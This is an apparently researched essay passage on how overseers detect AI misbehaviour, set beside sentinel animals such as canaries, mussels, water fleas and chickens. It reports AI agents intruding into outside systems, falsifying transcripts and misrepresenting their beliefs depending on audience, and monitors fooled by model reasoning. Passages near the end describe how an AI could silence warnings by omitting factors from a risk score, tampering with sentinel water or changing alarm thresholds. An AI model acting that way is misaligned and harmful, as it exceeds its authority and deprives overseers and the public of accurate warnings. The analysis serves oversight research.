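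The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Its tools had raised alarms that didn't depend on anything the agents reported. The failure came after the warning, as at Walkerton, where the commissioners received an inspection report and didn't follow it up. People correctly explained the scanning as part of a hacking test, which made the alarm seem less important.

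After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Some credentials used in the attack had been exposed on the public internet, so two unrelated attackers might have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account, which would be very hard to explain by coincidence. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

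Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after the break-in began. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. That was eight weeks after one of its teams first saw an agent using a message board.

### What the outside investigators had to rely on

OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the published account. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved.

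At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted how incomplete this set was, OpenAI provided more, for a total of about 1,300. To test the coverage of the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, but most transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The test was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

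The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. During work on a chart, one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an attempt to change Hugging Face's private code without making clear that the attempt was malicious. A second analysis agent that reviewed the episode suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR saw no specific sign that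 the analysis agents were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The transcripts indicate that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the same day Hugging Face reports shutting them out, so two companies' records support the basic course of events. Findings about why the agents acted as they did have no such support, because they are based on the agents' written reasoning as selected and summarised by a related model.

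### Evaluation runs that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations in six of those runs, across three separate incidents. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open.

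The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months when the company began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it was initially able to reach had noticed the intrusions.

One outside safeguard worked when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. PyPI's security systems detected the package and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. But nobody connected the package with Anthropic, which found out from its transcripts. A channel can inform an overseer only if the problem it detects can also be traced to the AI responsible.

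Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random 10 per cent sample of the runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

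Critics focused on the lack of other evidence. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomed the review but was concerned that there seemed to be no monitoring during the tests (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). In a September letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network traffic logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs would show connections to outside systems whatever the model wrote about them. Anthropic had already conceded that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

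The July search, which used AI to look for runs with possible internet access, also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August because they were gathering files for METR, which was about to begin its own investigation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This process found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and more often if its designers had the known cases in mind. The search also covered only what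 the transcripts recorded, and it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

### Taking a model's word for what it believed

In July, Anthropic had the transcripts of its three original incidents but still misinterpreted them. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. Its evidence was Claude's written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

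Researchers later restarted a model partway through the original transcript, changed the evidence in front of it and watched whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that it was real should have stopped the attack. Such evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

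The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers asked the model about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Because the model's answers depended on the audience, an overseer could hardly treat them as a plain account of what it had believed.

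In the experiments, researchers also reran an internal research model from earlier points in another incident, and in most cases it continued its attack. In the original run, the model had stopped after realising that the target was real, and in July Anthropic took some encouragement from this. The reruns weakened that hopeful reading by showing that the original transcript was not typical of the model's behaviour.

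A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as Anthropic's staff. Anthropic tested new AI monitors, designed to detect sabotage and recklessness in stored transcripts, on the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, but they caught the others. The separate copies of Mythos 5 did better with less context, as did the verifier in Sion and April's study, which didn't see the builder's reasoning. That suggests giving at least one checker the results of an AI's actions without the AI's explanation. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

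### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in the site's form as if it might have information about the case.

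The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. They then found the tip in the website's records, which listed it as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The police therefore had their own record of the event, which Anthropic's model couldn't change after submitting the form. They could use it to confirm what Anthropic told them, but it couldn't alert them, because the spam filter that protected detectives from a false lead had also put the form among the rejected tips, where nobody was likely to look for signs of an AI. The Harbour residents' complaints were in much the same position.

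Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the known cases as having had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because the website rejected the tip the model submitted. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing most of the cases with the organisations' own records. The Philadelphia police were able to make that comparison for their case.

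### Delays, and the cases nobody has found

The table compares what the AI or its developer had on record with what exposed each problem. Each delay runs from the event until the person or organisation named in the last column learned of it.

| Case | Record on the AI's side | What exposed the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database repair in SWE-chat | The agent's report that its change would work | The user restarted the server | Until the restart, for the user |
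| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents' transcripts and message board at OpenAI | Hugging Face's security records, then credentials and a server name that matched OpenAI's | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Three Claude intrusions | Stored test transcripts | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months, for Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | Transcripts that the first search overlooked | Gathering files for METR | About 7 months, for Anthropic |
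| Mythos 5's stated belief | Written reasoning that the internet was simulated | Reruns with altered evidence | About 6 weeks after Anthropic's first account, for its readers |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic's record of the model's actions | Anthropic's notice, which the website's records confirmed | 81 days, for the police |

Except in the database case, the developer already held relevant records before it understood the problem, so keeping more transcripts would not by itself have shortened these delays. Something also had to prompt a person to look. An alert from OpenAI's own security tool prompted its staff, who then needed Hugging Face's findings to confirm the connection. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

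These delays can't be treated as typical, because the table can include only problems that somebody exposed. Suppose two incidents begin every month, one that comes to light after a month and one that takes two years. After the first year, an observer will have seen about 11 of the quick ones and none of the slow ones, so the average delay will appear to be one month, although the true average is more than a year. Such an impression can change quickly. Until the January incident came to light in August, Anthropic's longest known delay was about three months.

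The selection also over-represents companies that search their files and publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the table partly because they did this, while a developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to which company's systems behave worst.

Some problems are much easier to expose than others because they leave outside records, such as traces of a break-in on someone else's computers or a false tip on someone else's website. If an AI drops a water sample or omits a district from a summary, it may leave no outside record, so public accounts probably underrepresent such cases. Checking a random sample, such as the 435 work reports, can reveal errors without waiting for a complaint, but only those that the records are good enough to establish. Yang and colleagues had to leave out 16 further reports that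 they couldn't resolve.

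## Laboratory tests of animals as warning instruments

If an AI skips a water sample, the utility's files won't show what was in the water, but an animal living there may still react to it. The reaction is a useful warning only if people can see it and it comes before they are in danger. Experimenters can test both conditions in a laboratory, where they know exactly what the animal has breathed or swum in.

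### What makes an animal an instrument

Toxicologists expose groups of animals to rising concentrations of a substance and record what share of each group reacts within a fixed time. Plotting the share against the concentration gives a *dose-response curve*. *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* describes one point on this curve, the *LC50*, as the concentration at which half the animals die. A steep curve is best for a warning, because with a shallow one some animals will react to harmless traces while others will not react to a dangerous dose.

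The reaction also has to persist as the dose rises. The human sense of smell does not reliably do this for hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous mine gas that smells of rotten eggs. Burrell and Seibert (1916) warn in *Gases found in coal mines*, a circular for miners, that smell is no longer a reliable guide at dangerous concentrations. One of them smelled the gas 200 feet from a shaft but did not find the smell strong at the shaft.

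Standard tests count the surviving animals after 24, 48 or 72 hours. *A Millifluidic System for Analysis of Daphnia magna Locomotory Responses* notes that this is slow and misses the effects of concentrations too low to kill. Most warning systems therefore monitor changes in behaviour rather than deaths.

A canary has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, just as the water board's outside laboratory does. If it sways or falls in 45 of 50 mine passages that contain dangerous gas, and in four of 200 that don't, its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. The warning must also allow enough *lead time*, which is the time from the warning to the harm, or to the moment when people would otherwise have noticed the harm. If the bird falls after three minutes and a rescue team would have collapsed after 20, the lead time is 17 minutes, and the team must be able to walk back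 to clean air in that time.

Toxicologists also call a species "sensitive" if small doses harm it. "Susceptible" is a clearer word for this, because a highly susceptible animal isn't always a good detector. It may react to many things that don't harm people.

### Canaries and carbon monoxide

The physiologist John Haldane investigated deaths in three British colliery explosions for his *Report to the secretary of state for the home department* (1896). At about the same time, he proposed that miners carry a small warm-blooded animal to detect carbon monoxide, which they had no other practical way to notice. According to Burrell and Seibert, a miner would have trouble detecting even 1.5 per cent of the gas with a safety lamp, and that much would overpower him almost at once.

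*Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review of the time, describes how 30 men climbing down into the Snaefell mine had difficulty breathing and turned back. Hurrying made them weaker and more breathless, and 19 died. Search parties later used "Dr. Haldane's mouse test" in the mine. Rats took twice as long as mice to react.

Carbon monoxide is poisonous because it binds to haemoglobin more readily than oxygen does. Canaries absorb it faster than people because small animals breathe much more air in proportion to their volume of blood, as Yant, Patty and colleagues explain in *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (1930). But the people nearby are absorbing it too, and Yant and colleagues warn that the margin of time "is not very wide".

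The US Bureau of Mines measured that margin by exposing animals and a man to air containing 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide. The Colliery Guardian (1913) printed the results:

| | First distress | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mouse | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Man, who left after 20 minutes | Very sick an hour later | None | 8 hours |

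The man felt little discomfort when he left, although he had already absorbed enough gas to make him ill for hours. Lead time should therefore be measured to the last moment when leaving would prevent the harm, which may be well before anyone feels unwell. If he had left when the canary first showed distress, he would have breathed the gas for a tenth as long. Pigeons would have been less useful, since The Colliery Guardian reported that they showed only slight distress after 11 minutes. The sparrows the Bureau tried did not survive captivity.

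The canary's advantage over the mouse was larger at the lower concentration. At 0.16 per cent, a bird showed distress after three minutes and fell from its perch after 18, while a mouse showed only slight weakness after an hour. Haldane thought a man at rest would probably collapse within an hour at 0.20 per cent, so a mouse might give him very little warning. The bird's time to first distress barely changed between the two concentrations, but it took six times as long to collapse at the lower one. At 0.16 per cent, a team that waited for the bird to fall would lose 15 minutes of warning.

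A canary's reaction is also easier to see than a mouse's, which International Coal News' *Coal mine flashback* gives as one reason the Bureau preferred canaries. According to Yant and colleagues, mice huddle in a corner of the cage and become inactive with use as well as with poisoning, so a sluggish mouse is not necessarily poisoned. This may help explain why early results disagree. A 1905 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past describes a British mines inspector whose tame mice became sluggish at only 0.1 per cent. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) gives about 0.20 per cent as the level at which mice begin to show much distress.

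Individual birds also varied, but the Colliery Guardian gave only a single time for each species. Yant and colleagues report that an occasional canary tolerated the gas unusually well and showed no symptoms until people were already suffering. Others sat quietly in cold air, which slowed their uptake of the gas. Carrying two birds would help if one was unusually tolerant, but much less in the cold, which affects both.

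The Bureau found that repeated exposure did not dull a canary's reaction, so a rescue station could test each bird in a known concentration of gas before relying on it.

British mines began replacing their last canaries with electronic detectors in the 1980s. In the Bureau's time, Harrington and Dyer had put the level at which canaries quickly show distress at 0.15 per cent, but they wrote that anything above 0.1 per cent quickly and seriously affects men doing hard work. A miner could therefore be in trouble beside a bird that looked well. Haldane thought that even 0.02 per cent might cause headache and disablement. An electronic detector can sound an alarm below that level, and its reading doesn't depend on a bird's temperament. The canary's advantage as an evidence channel was that miners saw it fall for themselves, whereas a networked detector's reading may pass through several pieces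 of software before it reaches anyone.

### Mussels that close and water fleas that stop swimming

Water utilities still use animals because no laboratory can test continuously for every chemical that might enter a river. A mussel opens its shell to feed and breathe, and closes it when something in the water disturbs it. GreenEvo's *SYMBIO biomonitoring system* describes a Polish system of eight mussels, each with a magnet stuck to its shell and a probe beside it that records how far the shell is open. *Freshwater Mussels as Sentinels for Safe Drinking Water Supply in Europe* (Ferreira-Rodríguez, Beggel and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 50 Polish treatment plants use mussels in this way to monitor the water of ten million people.

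Warsaw's waterworks has used mussels to help monitor its water since 2009. Its spokesperson explains the alarm rule in B2BLocal's *No, mussels don't shut off Warsaw's water supply if they sense toxins* (2025). A siren sounds and a signal appears on a monitor when six of the eight mussels stay closed for more than four minutes and the average opening of all eight falls below 25 per cent. The alarm doesn't cut off the water, contrary to a popular story. Staff take samples and decide what to do, and the utility's laboratories remain its main check on water quality.

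Requiring six mussels to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each mussel independently has a probability q of being closed, the probability that at least six of the eight are closed is

28q⁶(1 − q)² + 8q⁷(1 − q) + q⁸

In a hypothetical example, a mussel is closed 20 per cent of the time in clean water and 80 per cent of the time in contaminated water. An alarm based on one mussel would have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. If the alarm requires at least six of eight mussels to close, the sensitivity is still about 80 per cent, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.12 per cent. With a milder pollutant that gives each mussel only a 60 per cent chance of closing, the six-of-eight rule's sensitivity drops to 32 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single mussel.

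The calculation assumes that mussels in clean water close independently of one another. Ferreira-Rodríguez and colleagues note that mussels also react to changes in a river's flow that carry sediment. A flood could therefore close all eight together, which would be a common-cause failure. The waterworks in Łódź combines mussels with perch and luminescent bacteria, according to Tomczak and Dominiak's *Living Organisms in Water Quality Biomonitoring Systems*. Organisms this different are less likely to all react to the same harmless disturbance.

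Warsaw's mussels had never triggered an alarm by March 2025. If false alarms occur at a constant average rate, about 16 years without one implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that they happen no more than about once every five years. The record can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because it contains no known contamination that the mussels should have detected, and a disconnected monitor would have produced the same record. The utility could learn more by having someone secretly add a measured dose of ordinary salt to the tank, then checking whether the siren sounded and what the staff did next. Ferreira-Rodríguez and colleagues show that salt disrupts the normal opening and closing of a mussel's shell.

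Water can also exceed legal limits without the mussels reacting. Mussels are very susceptible to the insecticide dichlorvos but sometimes tolerate another, DDT. Reactions vary with the species, the season and the individual. Ferreira-Rodríguez and colleagues write that researchers still need to find the lowest concentration at which mussels react to each of the most likely pollutants in a river basin. Until then, an operator can't say whether the mussels would close at half the legal limit for a particular toxin or at 50 times the limit.

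Water fleas are small crustaceans, usually *Daphnia magna*, that laboratories breed for toxicity tests. Soldán (2021), in *Improvement of online monitoring of drinking water quality*, describes installing two water-flea monitors at the plant that supplies about three-quarters of Prague's drinking water. In each monitor, a camera films the animals in a small chamber. Software measures how fast they swim, where they are and how many have died, and combines the results into a toxicity index from 0 to 10. The device raises an alarm if the index rises far enough.

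The plant already had trout in tanks of untreated water, which staff watched through a camera about five metres away. Soldán thought the distance and the crowded tanks made unusual behaviour harder to spot. Trout also react very little to the toxins that some algae-like bacteria release into reservoirs in summer, while water fleas are highly susceptible to them.

But the treated water quickly killed all the water fleas in Soldán's preliminary tests, though it was fit for people to drink. The chlorine that protects people from bacteria had killed them. Just 0.017 milligrams of residual chlorine per litre kills half of young water fleas within 48 hours. The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 5 milligrams of free chlorine per litre, roughly 300 times as much. Bubbling air through the water still left an average of 0.1 milligrams per litre, so Soldán turned to sodium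 thiosulphate, a chemical that neutralises chlorine. The untreated water also killed some of the animals, probably because it came from deep in the reservoir and contained little oxygen. Aerating it first solved that problem.

When an instrument is meant to detect chemicals that nobody is measuring, it is hard to tell which alarms are false and therefore to work out a false-alarm rate. *Integrating Biological Early Warning Systems with High-Resolution Online Chemical Monitoring* (2024) reports a trial at a wastewater plant, where researchers ran a water-flea monitor and a similar device containing freshwater shrimps alongside frequent chemical analysis. The water-flea monitor exceeded its alarm threshold twice within 24 hours, and the shrimp monitor raised an alarm a day after the second. The researchers couldn't link the alarms to raised levels of the chemicals they measured. They did find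 a technical fault in which the camera sometimes failed to detect water fleas near the outlet and the software counted them as dead. That fault doesn't explain why the shrimps also reacted, and both species may have detected something the researchers weren't measuring.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the plant's staff to act on it. In 2010 an oil spill in Italy's Lambro river reached the Po the next day and threatened the water supply of a plant downstream. Ferreira-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the plant now has mussels at its intake and basins that hold three days' supply, so its staff can stop taking river water while they investigate.

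### How frogs compare with other animals

Biologists long treated frogs and other amphibians as early warnings of pollution because their skin is highly permeable and they are exposed to pollution both in water and on land. Jake Kerby of the University of South Dakota and colleagues tested this idea using a US Environmental Protection Agency database of toxicity tests on aquatic animals. Kaplan recounts in *Amphibians rarely give earliest warning of pollution* that they started with more than 28,000 tests and selected 73 chemicals for which the database had results on amphibians and many other animals, leaving 23,942 tests on 1,075 species. This let them compare how different groups of animals responded to the same chemicals.

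Amphibians were much less susceptible than many other animals to heavy metals, other inorganic chemicals and pesticides, but they were the most susceptible group to phenols, a class of organic compounds. Insects were the most susceptible to insecticides. Kaplan names brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals, as the most susceptible to metals and inorganic chemicals, but probably meant branchiopods, the group that includes water fleas, which laboratories test far more often.

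Kerby concluded that the presence of amphibians does not reliably show that a site is unpolluted, because more susceptible animals may already have disappeared. People notice when frogs stop calling, but seldom notice when freshwater mussels or mayfly larvae disappear. In a statement from the University of South Dakota, he still called frogs "potentially good indicators" but saw no evidence that they gave uniquely early warning.

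The toxicologist Rick Relyea replied that frogs might still warn of harm to other vertebrates, including people, even if they are poor guides to harm to insects and shellfish. He acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this. For an overseer trying to protect people, the comparison with other vertebrates is more relevant, because an animal that reacts before a mayfly does is of little use if mayflies react to every contaminant.

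Another objection to the tests is that LC50 values are often much higher than the concentrations found in the wild and reflect only deaths, as Egea-Serrano, Relyea and colleagues (2012) point out in *Understanding of the impact of chemicals on amphibians*. They combined 48 experiments that used realistic concentrations and found that, on average, pollutants reduced survival by 14.3 per cent and body mass by 7.5 per cent, and increased the frequency of abnormalities by 535 per cent. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four studies. They found no overall effect on how long the animals took to hatch or to change into adults. They did not analyse behaviour, so the full effect of the pollutants may be greater.

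These results show that a frog can be harmed long before it dies, and that limb deformities may be a better warning sign than deaths. Egea-Serrano and colleagues looked only at amphibians, so their results don't overturn Kerby's comparison. Water fleas and mussels may also be harmed at realistic concentrations, perhaps sooner.

### From a known dose to an unknown one

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what the animal is exposed to, but elsewhere the exposure depends on where the animal is. Half an hour after a test explosion in the Bureau of Mines' experimental mine, the air in a main passage contained 0.16 per cent carbon monoxide. At the end of a side passage 100 feet away, where the fans had not yet cleared the air, it contained 1.89 per cent. A canary in the main passage would not have shown how deadly the air in the side passage was, however well it had performed in laboratory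 tests.

Field conditions can also change the reaction. Egea-Serrano and colleagues found that pollutants reduced amphibian survival more in outdoor enclosures than in laboratories, possibly because the animals also had to cope with other stresses. By contrast, Smart Water Magazine reports that utilities release mussels after three months because they become resistant to pollution. Researchers can tell how much these differences matter only by comparing animals in the field with direct measurements of the hazard.

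None of these tests involved an opponent, but a polluter or an AI that wanted to keep the siren quiet could exploit the limits they reveal. Warsaw's spokesperson says that only a sudden, collective closure of the mussels counts as a sign of stress, so a pollutant that increased slowly might never trigger the alarm. A contaminant that mussels tolerate wouldn't trigger it either. The board in the invented city would have to be especially careful about bacteria, because experiments with salt and insecticides don't show that mussels would close in response to the bacteria that make people ill.

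An AI could tamper with the equipment around the animals more easily than with the animals themselves. The water for Prague's water fleas must be treated before it reaches them, and an AI that controlled this step could send them clean water from another source. Soldán also cites a US recommendation that biological warning systems be automated and allow remote control. This helps utilities with unstaffed sites, but if the AI that runs the plant can control the warning system remotely, it can raise the alarm threshold or switch off the camera.

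## Field comparisons of sentinel species with direct measurement

Researchers test a sentinel species in the field by using it alongside other ways of detecting the same hazard, and by checking whether people nearby were later harmed. They have done this most thoroughly for West Nile virus in the United States, where health agencies have monitored dead birds, caged chickens and mosquitoes in the same places for years.

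### Matching a sentinel to a disease

In 2007 Halliday and colleagues published a framework for deciding whether a group of animals would make a useful sentinel for an infectious disease. *Domestic Dogs Exposed to Orthopoxvirus in Urban Areas of Brazil* (2025) reduces it to three conditions. The animals must show a detectable response, such as antibodies. They must have some connection to the people at risk, such as living near them. The infection must have a route to both the animals and the people.

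The Brazilian dogs met only the first two conditions. Some had antibodies to orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the dogs lived close to people. But the researchers couldn't establish how they had been exposed, so an infected dog might indicate a risk to its owner too, or only to dogs.

West Nile virus fits the framework much better. It circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and people catch it from mosquito bites. American crows often die from it, and anyone can notice a dead crow, although only a laboratory can establish what killed it. Chickens stay healthy but produce antibodies, so an agency can keep the same flock all season and test its blood every week or two. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* (2018) adds that an ideal sentinel should not help spread the disease. Chickens don't, because the virus never becomes concentrated enough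 in their blood to infect another mosquito.

A sentinel chicken stays in its coop, so a positive test shows roughly where and when an infected mosquito bit it. A crow can fly elsewhere after it is infected, so the place where it dies is weaker evidence of where the virus is. In 1999, Connecticut and New Jersey had infected birds in 18 counties between them but no human cases. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* suggests that some birds may have caught the virus in one county and died in another.

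In several parts of the United States, the main mosquito carriers of the virus feed mostly on birds until late summer and then bite people more often. So crows, unlike a miner's canary, can start dying before most people have been exposed.

Halliday and colleagues also considered whether anyone would see the response. Even a highly susceptible crow gives no warning if it dies in a field where nobody walks.

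### Dead birds, chickens and mosquitoes side by side

New York State received reports of 71,332 sick or dead birds in 2000. Eidson, Kramer and colleagues (2001), in *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus*, found that infected dead birds gave the first confirmation of the virus in 60 of the state's 62 counties, more than three months before people began to fall ill.

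Finding the virus early in birds does not reliably predict human illness. *Early-Season Avian Deaths from West Nile Virus as Warnings of Human Infection* compares US counties in 2001. Of the 93 that reported an infected bird before 5 August, 28 later had a human case, compared with 11 of the 235 that did not. Early infected birds were therefore reported in 28 of the 39 counties with human cases, a sensitivity of 72 per cent, and in 65 of the 289 without, a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, and an early infected bird raised the probability of a human case in a county from 12 to 30 per cent. That is a good reason to look harder, but most counties with an early infected bird had no human cases. Search effort may also explain some of the link, since a county that searches diligently for infected birds may also test more patients.

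In *Environmental Predictors of Human West Nile Virus Infections, Colorado*, Patnaik, Juliusson and Vogt (2007) compared four kinds of evidence in three counties around Denver during the 2003 epidemic. They counted a human case as predicted if an infected specimen had turned up within two kilometres at any time before the person fell ill. Dead birds predicted 51 per cent of 404 cases, mosquitoes 20 per cent, horses 14 per cent and chickens 1 per cent. Colorado stopped using the chickens in 2004.

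The chickens scored poorly mostly because they were kept at only three sites, and circles with a two-kilometre radius around those sites cover less than 38 square kilometres of a region with more than a million people. Dead birds predicted 60 per cent of urban cases but 27 per cent of rural ones, because the system relied on residents to find the birds. All four methods together predicted only 35 per cent of cases in June and July, compared with 72 per cent in August, so they did worst at the start of the season, when a warning would have been most useful.

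Healy, Reisen and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the Efficiency and Cost of West Nile Virus Surveillance Methods*, used nine years of data from three mosquito-control districts in California to make a fairer comparison. They paired each chicken flock with the nearest mosquito trap, on average 1.5 kilometres away, and counted only dead birds within that distance of the flock. At least one method detected the virus in 524 of the 2,812 weeks they examined at these sites.

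| | Dead birds | Mosquito traps | Chicken flocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weeks detected, April to June | 14% | 71% | 38% |
| Positive weeks detected, July and August | 11% | 49% | 62% |
| Positive weeks detected, September and October | 9% | 32% | 72% |
| Median lead over chickens in first detecting the virus | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | n/a |
| Average cost per bird, trap or flock per week | $65 | $72 | $111 |

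Chickens were slow but became the most sensitive method from July. Traps and flocks together detected 93 per cent of the positive weeks. The difference in first detection between dead birds and mosquitoes was small enough to be due to chance.

Healy and colleagues found that testing dead birds was the most cost-effective method, with about three more positive results per $1,000 than either alternative, although dead birds look poor in the first three rows of the table. The agencies paid only for birds that somebody had found, and 34 per cent of those carried the virus, compared with 10 per cent of trap samples and 14 per cent of flock samples. But positive results per dollar doesn't account for places where nobody reports dead birds. Over the nine years, the district around Sacramento, which had many crows and a publicity campaign, tested 4,382 dead birds. Coachella Valley tested 79, so an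 agency that relied on dead birds there would have saved money but learned very little.

None of these percentages is a true sensitivity, because a week counted as positive only if at least one method detected the virus. Weeks when the virus was present but all three methods missed it were therefore left out. Healy and colleagues also measured detection of the virus, not human illness.

They also found that most flocks were larger than necessary. Seven chickens detected the virus in 91 per cent of the cases where the full flock did, and about as early. Chickens in one coop are exposed to the same local mosquitoes, so an extra bird there adds less information than a bird somewhere else would. Similarly, a third laboratory using the same growth plates added little for the water board.

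Chickens had a better reputation as sentinels before West Nile virus arrived. *Experimental infection of chickens as candidate sentinels for West Nile virus* (2001) reports that testing them had detected earlier mosquito-borne viruses in California more sensitively and cheaply than testing mosquitoes or wild birds. A sentinel's record with one hazard is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect a similar one.

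Agencies can also seek out wild birds instead of waiting for the public to report them. *West Nile virus surveillance using sentinel birds* (2024) reviews 11 years of active testing of crows and their relatives in northern Italy. At least one source detected the virus in 79 of the 99 seasons it evaluates. The virus was found in birds in 73 of those seasons and in human patients in 60. In the region of Emilia-Romagna, mosquito trapping cost 2.5 times as much as the bird programme.

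### When a warning counts as a false alarm

California's health agencies combine these sources into a single score. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the California mosquito-borne virus surveillance & response plan* (2022) describes the method. For each two-week window, an agency rates temperature, mosquito numbers, infection in mosquitoes and other factors from 1 to 5, then averages the ratings. An average of 2.6 or more calls for emergency planning, and 4.1 or more indicates epidemic conditions.

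The agency averages whatever factors it has data for, so a missing factor can change the result. Suppose temperature scores 3, mosquito infection 2 and dead birds 5. The average is 3.3, which calls for emergency planning. If nobody tests the dead birds, the average falls to 2.5, which counts as a normal season. An AI that compiled such a score could lower it by leaving out a high-scoring factor, without altering any readings.

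In *Comparison of Enzootic Risk Measures for Predicting West Nile Disease, Los Angeles*, Kwan, Park and colleagues (2012) tested the combined score against human infections between 2004 and 2010. At the planning threshold, the score was high in 40 of the 41 two-week periods when people caught the virus and in 28 of the 151 when nobody did. This gives a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent. People caught the virus in 21 per cent of all periods, but in less than 1 per cent of those with a low score.

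The score never raised a false alarm at the epidemic threshold, but it was that high in only 13 of the 41 periods. In 2004 it reached the threshold after 39 people had already fallen ill.

This way of scoring penalises early warnings, which a health agency would want. If the score rises a month before the first infection, the periods in between count as false alarms. An overseer should also look at lead time. By the dates Kwan and colleagues give, the combined score reached the planning threshold before the first human case in six of the seven years, but the median lead was only nine days, and in 2006 it reached the threshold three weeks after the first case. An index based on mosquitoes alone, with a very low threshold, preceded the first human case in all seven years, by a median of eight weeks. But they chose that threshold using the same seven years of data, so it may do less well in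 future.

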